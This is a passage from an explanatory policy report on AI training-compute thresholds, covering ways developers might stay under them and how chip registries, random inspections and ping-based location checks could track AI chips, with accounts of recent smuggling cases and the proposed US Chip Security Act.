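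If training the small model and expanding it take more than 10^25 FLOP in total, EU rules probably cover the expanded model, because the Commission tells developers to count the compute used to train existing parameters that they build into a new model. The executive order left this unclear, and SB 1047 would have covered an expanded model only if the starting model was already above its threshold.

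Neither approach addresses cases where the total training compute really is lower. For those cases, Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the threshold for expanded models, to 5 × 10^24 operations in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or reduce it to about a fifth to allow for the largest savings. Most of the experiments they cite used small models from 2018 and 2019, such as BERT and GPT-2, so savings of that size at 10^25 operations are an extrapolation. A threshold that depends on the training method would also need the same records as any other check, namely the starting checkpoint and the date when the developer added parameters.

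### More computation for each answer

A developer can also train a smaller model and use more computing on each question, for example by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning, or by generating many answers and having a program pick the best. This computing, called inference, happens when people use the model. Neither the EU's count nor the American texts that Pistillo and Villalobos studied included it.

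By one estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request can substitute for about 100 times more training compute. Beyond that, the gains usually level off, except in mathematics and coding, where much larger increases can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. One proposed remedy is to convert the extra computation per request into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the count. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer raised that to 10^14 FLOP, the model would count as 10^26 FLOP.

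Pistillo and Villalobos see two problems with this. Using more inference makes every request more expensive, so it may be a poor way to avoid a threshold, and a regulator would have to watch hundreds of smaller models that might be used this way. A third problem is that customers can often choose how long a model works on a question, so one model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The conversion rate also differs between tasks. It seems more practical to keep inference out of the compute figure and require developers to test the model with as much computation as its users can buy.

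In reinforcement learning, the model generates large numbers of attempts, called rollouts, during training. The Commission's general rule appears to include this inference because it contributes to the model's capabilities. The compute formula in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts eight operations per parameter for each rollout token, compared with six for ordinary training. The extra two are for generating the token. An auditor who used six throughout would miss a quarter of the compute in this stage, and more if the developer discarded many attempts.

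### Does avoiding the threshold defeat itself?

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is hard to circumvent, because a developer that cuts it will generally get a less capable and so less risky model. Their argument assumes a given model design and training method, and they regarded better algorithms as gradual progress rather than active evasion. They also recommended counting only pre-training compute. Later stages usually added about 1% to this figure, and the largest addition they knew of, excluding a small robotics model, was about 14%.

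In *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), Cohere, a company that develops language models, warned that developers would hold down training compute and raise performance by other means. The paper drew on an essay by Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research arm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Cohere's best-known evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model with few parameters can still use a lot of training compute if it is trained on enough data. Llama-3 8B was also newer, so the comparison mostly shows that methods improved, which Heim and Koessler had already allowed for.

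Heim and Koessler's advice to leave out post-training has held up less well. In Olmo 3's largest reasoning model, the final stages specific to that version took about 9% as many chip-hours as the base, according to Morrison and colleagues, which is still within Heim and Koessler's range. Chip-hours are only a rough guide here, because the chips that updated the model sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for new attempts to train on. For Composer 2, the later training was about three times the base. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's own share of the total for its successor, Composer 2.5, at 85%, or nearly six times the base. Cursor confirmed that Composer 2.5 used the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2.

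Cursor's figures need care because they describe a specialised coding model, come from the company or from secondary reporting, and, for Composer 2, include further pre-training on code as well as reinforcement learning. They are also weak evidence of how a developer of the largest general models divides its compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a set of controlled experiments, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, but in a model with only 20 million parameters. On one of the main measures, larger models in the same study gained little from more reinforcement learning. Even so, a rule that ignored post-training would have missed most of the compute used to train Composer 2, so the EU was right to count post-training.

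Heim and Koessler's larger claim holds for a developer that trains less and changes nothing else, but it fails for distillation, because the student model benefits from computing that nobody counts. Their paper also cites estimates that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Cohere and Hooker were right that developers can raise capability without raising the count. They didn't show that developers do this to avoid regulation, and DeepSeek and Cursor had an obvious commercial reason to save money. The evidence is weaker for distillation than for reinforcement learning, because the savings from distillation were measured mostly on models far smaller than those near a threshold.

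*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) offers a way to decide how broad the count should be. If passing the threshold only means registering a model, including one unnecessarily just adds some paperwork. Lawmakers could therefore count a teacher model's training compute towards the threshold for notification, and base heavier duties on what the student model can do. Casper and colleagues would support this with an itemised report listing each of the developer's activities, the compute it used and the reason for anything left out. They would also add a separate threshold for development cost. A developer that replaces computer-generated data with human work lowers its compute but raises its spending, which would appear in its invoices.

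## Counting AI chips from the factory to the buyer

The checks described so far start with a developer the regulator already knows about. A developer that secretly trained a large model would still have needed thousands of AI chips, which only a few companies can make. If a regulator could count the chips as they leave the factory and track each one to its owner, it would know which organisations have enough hardware to cross a threshold.

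### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but doesn't make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips in its fabrication plants, or fabs. A fab prints many copies of a chip's circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Workers then cut up the wafer and test the pieces, and a packaging plant joins the good ones to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which holds a model's parameters while the chip works on them. Server makers mount the finished chips in computers, often eight to a machine, and sell them to cloud companies, AI developers or distributors.

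| Stage | Main companies | Record of the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon; Huawei in China | Orders placed with the fab |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung; SMIC in China | Wafers started, finished and shipped |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks shipped to packaging plants |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Working chips, each with its own identification number |
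| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Super Micro | Server serial numbers, and which chips are in each server |
| Distribution and resale | Many firms of all sizes | Invoices, shipping papers, export and customs declarations |
| End use | Cloud companies, AI developers, governments | Delivery receipts, data-centre leases, equipment lists |

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. In 2023 Shavit estimated that fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make efficient AI chips, and suggested continuous video monitoring of their key machines. A country would struggle to add a secret plant, because other governments could track sales of the lithography machines that print the circuits. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced of these machines.

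A wafer count gives only the maximum number of chips. Some pieces on a wafer are usually faulty, so a plant that wanted to hide chips could record working ones as scrap. Memory shipments provide a second count. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so if memory makers shipped five million stacks for H100s, that would be enough for at most a million chips. A company that secretly finished another 50,000 would have to find another 250,000 stacks.

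The records get weaker after server assembly. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher interviewed in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), points out that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Exporters in the United States must file an electronic declaration for any shipment that is worth $2,500 or more or that needs an export licence, according to Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn account of a smuggling case. But most AI chips that American companies sell abroad come from factories in other countries, so many never pass through an American port.

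### How a chip registry would work

A chip registry is a record of who owns each AI chip and where it is. In Shavit's version, the record starts at the chip factory. Each company that handles the wafers or chips is responsible for them until it hands them on, so the last recorded holder is accountable for any that go missing. When a chip reaches its final owner, the registry links the chip's identification number to that owner, who must report any later sale or damage.

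The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a narrower version in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, would collect the data through export licences that it would normally approve. Owners would report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. Every two weeks, BIS would pick some chips at random and ask their owners to present them.

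CNAS designed this registry for export controls, so it covers only exported chips. A regulator using it to check training thresholds would miss the largest American developers' domestic data centres. The regulator would need a registry closer to Shavit's, with reports from fabs, sellers and owners. That registry would also have to cover companies such as Google, which design chips largely for their own data centres and so don't leave the usual sales records.

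With those reports, the regulator could compare the makers' totals with the owners':

Missing chips = chips made − chips still held by makers and sellers − chips registered by owners − chips reported destroyed

Suppose packaging plants report a million working chips. Makers and sellers still hold 60,000, and owners have registered 915,000 and reported another 15,000 destroyed. That leaves 10,000 chips unaccounted for. The regulator could then look up their identification numbers and question the last recorded holder of each.

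Researchers and journalists have made similar comparisons on a smaller scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics can also disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap is a good reason to investigate but does not show how many chips were smuggled.

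Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, might have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) allows that possibly none of them went to China.

The totals would still match if an owner kept chips on the registry after secretly selling them. Random inspections are meant to catch this. CNAS calculates how many chips to inspect with this formula:

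Inspections = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

- p is the confidence the inspectors want.
- N is the number of missing chips they want to be able to notice.
- S is the number of chips on the registry.

If 10,000 out of a million registered chips were missing, inspectors would need to check 229 at random to have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. CNAS proposes repeating this every six months, at a total cost of about $11 million a year. Because inspectors choose chips from the registry, they can't find one that was never registered. The regulator therefore needs the factory counts as well.

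### From chips to training capacity

A regulator can convert a number of chips into FLOP with the chip formula used earlier to check Meta's figure. At 40% utilisation, one H100 running for 90 days performs:

(989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,250 H100s running for 90 days, and reaching the 10^26 threshold takes about 32,500. Both chip counts depend heavily on utilisation and on how long the developer is willing to wait.

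| Training run | H100s needed for 10^25 FLOP | H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days at 20% utilisation | 6,500 | 65,000 |
| 90 days at 40% utilisation | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| 90 days at 60% utilisation | 2,170 | 21,700 |
| One year at 40% utilisation | 800 | 8,000 |

For other chips, analysts use H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates them by dividing a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Epoch AI uses the same method and counts 400 of the older A100s as 126 H100-equivalents, so matching the speed of 3,250 H100s would take about 10,300 A100s. The newer B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100. The unit measures only speed, but a large training run also needs a lot of memory and fast connections between chips. Older chips are therefore less useful than their H100-equivalent figure suggests.

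A regulator that knows how many chips a developer has can estimate whether it could have crossed a threshold, but not whether it did, because developers also use the same chips to answer users' questions and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, a large American developer, had around 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 0.5% of them, and one of 10^26 FLOP about 5%. Even with a perfect list of xAI's chips, a regulator could not tell which models the company had trained.

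The registry would be more useful for ruling out small owners. A company with 300 H100s would need about 650 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, even at 60% utilisation. The regulator could reasonably drop such a company from the list unless it also rented chips.

The conversion also affects how many inspections the registry would need. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so the whole stock was roughly 22 million. If each were a single chip, inspectors would have to check about 15,600 to be 90% confident of noticing that 3,250 were missing. Doing this twice a year would cost about $17 million at CNAS's 2023 prices, much less than the $130 million that 3,250 chips would cost at CNAS's assumed price of $40,000 each. Getting every owner in the world to register and cooperate would be much harder than paying for the inspections.

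### How many chips escape tracking

The best evidence of how many chips can disappear from the records comes from smuggling to China, which continues despite American export controls and the risk of prison for sellers. This is only indirect evidence about compliance with training thresholds. The buyers of smuggled chips may never have trained a model near a threshold, and a developer that wanted to evade one could buy its chips legally and not disclose the training run.

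In 2023 CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. Its estimate for 2024 was about 140,000, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. It reached the 2024 figure mainly by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

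Epoch AI's estimate covers smuggling up to the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and it combines two methods:

- **Chips leaving the legal market.** Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody had detected. The result was about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.
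- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI followed CNAS in multiplying the number of sellers by their sales, and added an allowance for chips that buyers brought in without using a dealer. This gave about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The first method depends mostly on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the top of the range as 60%. Epoch AI based these numbers partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from those for chip smuggling. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the chips in the detailed list of allegations. If the Megaspeed chips turned out to be in a warehouse, the list would shrink by more than a third.

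Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. She doesn't name the source, but Epoch AI's estimate, counted in chips instead of H100-equivalents, is 466,000, with a range of 211,000 to 1.1 million. A ChinaTalk analyst's figure of 452,000 looks similar but is in H100-equivalents. All three are fairly close, but this is weaker support than three independent estimates would give, because the ChinaTalk estimate and half of Epoch AI's build on CNAS's work.

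Even 290,000 H100-equivalents, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, could support about 90 training runs at once, each reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. But many of the chips went to separate buyers. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. If those 2,000 were H100s, they would take about five months to reach the threshold, while 300 would take well over two years. For someone checking training thresholds, the worrying cases are the few in which one network moved tens of thousands of chips.

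### How two smuggling schemes came to light

The largest case so far involves people linked to Super Micro, a California server maker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China this way in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

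The server maker's compliance staff put some shipments on hold and began audits as the customer's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the defendants worked to get the holds lifted, arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest the customer had enough data-centre space. The defendants also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, some of which stood in for the real ones at the company's audit in August 2025 and at a Commerce Department inspection in December. Surveillance cameras filmed a contractor and a broker preparing the dummies, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

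That contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The company is not a defendant.

The Justice Department did not say what first prompted its investigation. The clearest warning sign in the charges is that the customer was buying far more servers than it had room to use. A regulator could look for the same mismatch by comparing registry entries with data-centre leases and electricity contracts, and confirming the leases with the landlords.

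A registry alone, though, would probably have listed the Southeast Asian company as the owner and raised no alarm. Serial numbers also offer little protection. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Allen cited a 2024 press investigation which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. A regulator therefore also needs a way to confirm a chip's location after its sale, which the proposed Chip Security Act would require.

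In the second case, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). Fox's complaint, which concerns another man accused of working with the same network, describes how agents found one of the network's shipments. On 10 May 2025, a representative of an American logistics company told them about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, an undercover agent there watched workers cover Nvidia's labels with labels reading "Sandkyan", a brand that appears not to exist. The agents seized more than $30 million of chips and other equipment.

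The agents then searched the shipping company's export declarations. Since March, the company had been declaring "adapters" and similar goods bound for an air-freight centre near Toronto. It gave no export classification number and stated that the goods needed no licence. These filings helped the agents understand the scheme but hadn't exposed it, because none of them mentioned AI chips.

A registry that tracked chips from the factory might have done better. The Houston company had bought at least $60 million of chips from an American seller, so the registry would have listed it as the owner of chips it no longer had. CNAS's registry could have missed these chips, because the smugglers told sellers that some of them were for American customers and disguised them before export.

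### Chips that a registry would miss

A registry started today would lack records from the factory onward for the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, and for chips sold since. Makers' sales records would identify many of the first buyers, and governments could order current owners to declare their chips. But if owners left out 1% of the stock, the undeclared chips would be enough for six training runs of 10^26 FLOP, each lasting 90 days.

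This gap would shrink as old chips failed and newer, faster ones made up more of the total. That could take a long time. CNAS estimated that only about 5% of A100s in heavy use fail each year. Shavit concluded that untracked chips limit how small a training run such a system can reliably detect.

Chips designed and made in China are a more lasting problem. Huawei designs its Ascend chips and has them made in Chinese fabs, so counts from TSMC and the big memory makers could miss them altogether. Outsiders disagree on how many there are. Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 Ascend 910B and 910C chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, while American officials thought it could make at most about 200,000.

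Epoch AI argued that this supply was too scattered among developers, and too prone to defects, to train the very largest models, but the European threshold is much lower than the compute those models require. If 5,000 Ascend chips each ran at half the speed of an H100, they could reach 10^25 FLOP in about four months. The EU AI Act would apply to the resulting model if its developer offered it in Europe, whatever chips it had used. A European regulator would need factory and ownership records from China, or evidence from the model itself, to check the developer's compute figure.

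## Checking where chips are after sale

A chip registry records where each chip should be, but a smuggler can move a chip without changing the record. Location verification means any method of confirming where a chip is after its sale. In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared these methods in *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wrote it with export controls in mind, where the main worry is that a chip has ended up in China. A regulator checking compliance with training thresholds could use the same methods to confirm that a developer's chips are where the developer says they are.

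### Five kinds of check

In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise lists five methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. The three types of geolocation use satellites, network connections or the timing of signals.

The CSET team judged each method by four criteria. Roughly, a method is verifiable if someone other than the owner can confirm the result, accurate if the result is precise enough to tell an allowed place from a forbidden one, secure if a dishonest owner can't easily fake the result, and repeatable if the regulator can run the check again later. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification, the timing method, met all four.

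| Method | How it works | How an owner might defeat it | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and examines the chips | Dummy servers; chips brought in for the visit | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chosen chips to an inspector | Sending them from somewhere else | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Staged or computer-generated video | No |
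| Inventory software | A program on the owner's machines reports which chips are there | Altering the program or its reports | No |
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | A receiver calculates its position from satellite signals | Imitation satellite signals | No |
| Network topology | Software infers the location from the networks the chip connects to | Sending traffic through another country | No |
| Ping | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Copying the chip's secret key | Yes |

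All the rejected methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The usual problem is that the chip's owner controls the evidence. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country they are in, but a smuggler would have little reason to run it honestly. Nvidia would not say whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

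GPS has a different weakness, which is that anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate the satellites' faint signals. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* describes gangs that already fake GPS signals while stealing shipments of data-centre equipment.

Physical inspection met the criteria, but a careless inspection is easy to fool. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that dummy servers stood in for real ones at a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector who only reads labels would miss the substitution. Switching on a server and checking each chip's identity electronically would make the inspector much harder to deceive.

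### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors can't examine every chip, so they would check some at random. The arithmetic is the same as for Shavit's weight snapshots. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, about 300 checks will find at least one of them with 95% probability. That number depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the registry, so a large registry needs few more checks than a small one. But 1% of a large registry is a lot of computing power. The table assumes a registry of a million H100s, with the missing ones running at 40% utilisation.

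| Missing chips | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time the missing chips need to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 299 | 29 days |
| 3,250 | 921 | 90 days |
| 1,000 | 2,995 | About 290 days |

A regulator could therefore make 300 checks, find every chip in place, and still miss enough hardware for several training runs above the European threshold.

The inspectors also have to choose individual chips at random, wherever in the world those chips are. Visiting a few data centres and checking many chips at each would save travel, but it could easily miss a loss concentrated at one site. Suppose the chips are spread evenly over 100 sites and the missing 1% all came from one of them. Checking 300 chips at a single randomly chosen site would find the loss only one time in a hundred. Choosing 300 chips at random from the whole registry gives the promised 95% chance of finding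 it, but the inspectors would have to visit about 95 sites.

Inspections are also less reliable when chip owners know the date, because they can change what inspectors will find. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill, now before the US Congress, allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but this objection requires little.

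### How a ping limits the distance

Ping-based verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of the key can produce but that others can check.
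3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
4. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and converts it into the greatest distance the chip could be from the server.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 of them going each way:

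Maximum distance = 200 × (10 / 2) = 1,000 km

The chip is usually much closer than this, because cables don't run straight and signing takes time. Both only make the limit looser. (A suspicious regulator would use 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, because radio links come close to it. The limit is then 1,500 km.)

Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply from them within 10 milliseconds. Shenzhen, the Chinese city where much of this trade takes place, is about 2,600 km away, so a round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, or 17 at the speed of light in a vacuum. The reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but not Malaysia, whose data centres in Johor are just across the water.

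A slow reply reveals little about where a chip is. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km of the server, which includes both Singapore and Shenzhen, and a congested network could easily explain the delay. An owner can add delay but can't remove it, so a chip can seem farther from a server than it is but never nearer. The method therefore suits rules that put the burden of proof on the owner, because an owner who wants to pass has good reason to arrange a fast connection. In 2025, CNAS proposed that chip designers provide software that owners could use to show that a chip is not in China.

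More servers narrow the area, since the chip must be within the limit set by each one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, describes chips pinging a dozen or more servers. The method also seems to work on existing hardware. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated it on H100s, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* discusses adding it through a firmware update.

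The timing shows only how far away the key is, so the regulator has to assume that the key is still inside the chip. If someone copied the key to an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer could answer promptly while the chip worked in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access to a chip could extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by small quirks of its hardware, and their prototype identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

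### Pings and inspections compared on cost

The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that met its criteria, pings and physical inspections. For each scenario, the team modelled the cost of each method and how many diverted chips it would be expected to find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

This lopsided result makes sense because pinging another chip costs almost nothing once the servers and software exist, whereas every inspection takes someone's time. If 10,000 of a million chips had been smuggled abroad, 300 random inspections would find three of them on average. Pings could query all million chips, and even if smugglers had copied the keys of nine in every ten missing chips, the other 1,000 would still fail to answer from the right place. Inspectors would need to check about 100,000 chips to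 find as many. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), put the cost of a timing system at under $1 million.

Running millions of scenarios reduces the risk of relying on one unlucky set of numbers, but it doesn't correct an error that all the scenarios share. A simulation also lacks determined smugglers looking for a way around the system. Chips found per dollar is an odd measure for a threshold regulator because it treats 3,000 chips that 3,000 people smuggled separately the same as 3,000 chips in one building, and only the chips in one building could easily be used for a large training run. The owner of that building would also be most able to pay for extracting keys.

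A chip that doesn't respond still needs follow-up. CNAS estimates that about 5% of A100s in heavy use fail each year, so an honest owner of 100,000 could have 5,000 stop responding in a year, enough hardware for a training run above the European threshold. A dishonest owner could report missing chips as broken, so inspectors would have to see the broken chips, or at least a random sample of them. This seems the best use of their time. CSET's *Export Controls* page similarly concludes from the cost study that the most effective system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections.

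Feldgoise also warns that pings have serious limitations. He expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and to make smuggling more expensive, but thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location verification a legal requirement for AI chips exported from the United States. Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version. Eight House members from both parties introduced theirs on 15 May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. By February 2026 the bill had 9 supporters in the Senate and 33 in the House, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* (2026). (GeoComply sells location-checking technology and would like the bill to pass.)

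The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. As Rehman quotes it, the Commerce Department would have one year after enactment to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and pings as ways companies could comply.

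An attestation is only the company's word, so it would fail CSET's test of security. It therefore matters who chooses the method. Rehman reads the March text as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department, while the Foundation for American Innovation says chipmakers are free to adopt any feasible mechanism. CSET sensibly recommends letting companies choose, but only among methods that meet all four criteria.

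The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

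That is a sponsor's recollection of private talks, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the demonstrations on H100s also make it hard to believe that timing a chip's reply is infeasible. The association's word "untested" is easier to defend, if it refers to a system covering millions of chips whose owners may be trying to cheat it.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects more broadly that real-time tracking can't work at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque installations. A ping avoids some of this problem because the server sending it needs only a prompt reply from the chip, not a map of the installation. Pinging also doesn't have to be continuous.

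**Would location checks make chips less secure?** Nvidia has warned about "kill switches", features that let someone disable a chip remotely, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to the bill's clause on kill switches and replies that ping software would only confirm a chip's approximate region. The worry has some basis, because IAPS suggested that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in forbidden places, though this would take on-chip mechanisms beyond those needed for pings.

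*Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026), a law-journal critique, also raises concerns about cybersecurity, ambiguous wording and weak enforcement. Any new firmware can contain mistakes, and a mistake in this firmware would be present in a great many chips. Assurances about the firmware's purpose don't address this risk, but independent testing before release would help.

In response to privacy concerns, the CAIS Action Fund argues that chip operators already collect more revealing data, such as each chip's power use and temperature, and that the bill doesn't permit government surveillance. This seems right for a check that only shows which country a chip is in. Customers may still dislike reporting to a foreign government at all. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, said in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that the requirement could backfire if the aim is to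 keep America ahead in AI.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied in 2025 that chips were being diverted but conceded the problem before a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on the same day Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, approved adding the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

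The House text of the defense bill of 8 December included the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The Chip Security Act was still a bill at that point. If it became law on that schedule, the one-year deadline in the March text would put its first requirements as late as the end of 2027.

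### What a confirmed location tells a threshold regulator

If a chip responds from the right area, the regulator can be fairly confident that nobody has shipped it to another continent. Counting these chips gives a better estimate of how much computing power each country or region holds, and if a large group of them stop responding at the same time, that is worth investigating. The American bill would only partly help because, like CNAS's registry, it covers only exported chips.

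The area that a reply time can confirm is also much larger than a building. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts a chip within 200 km of the server, which is enough to show that it isn't in China but can't distinguish a declared data centre from an undeclared one across town. Narrowing the limit to 10 km would require a reply within a tenth of a millisecond, and the chip may need longer than that to sign its reply. The regulator could put a trusted server inside the data centre, but would then have to make sure that nobody moved it.

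Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a variation that may suit threshold checks better. Neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group. This indicates how many chips are in one place but not where that place is, and the number matters more for a large training run.

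A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that Chinese companies have been using Nvidia chips in American data centres over the internet, with the Commerce Department's knowledge. Those chips would pass every location check. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a server in Singapore that might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

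IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify. A training-compute threshold concerns use. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports location pings, stresses that they would not let anyone see what models the chips are training. That protects privacy, but it also means a regulator could not use the pings to detect a training run over the threshold. All of a large developer's chips could respond to pings from the right place while a small share of them worked on an undeclared training run.

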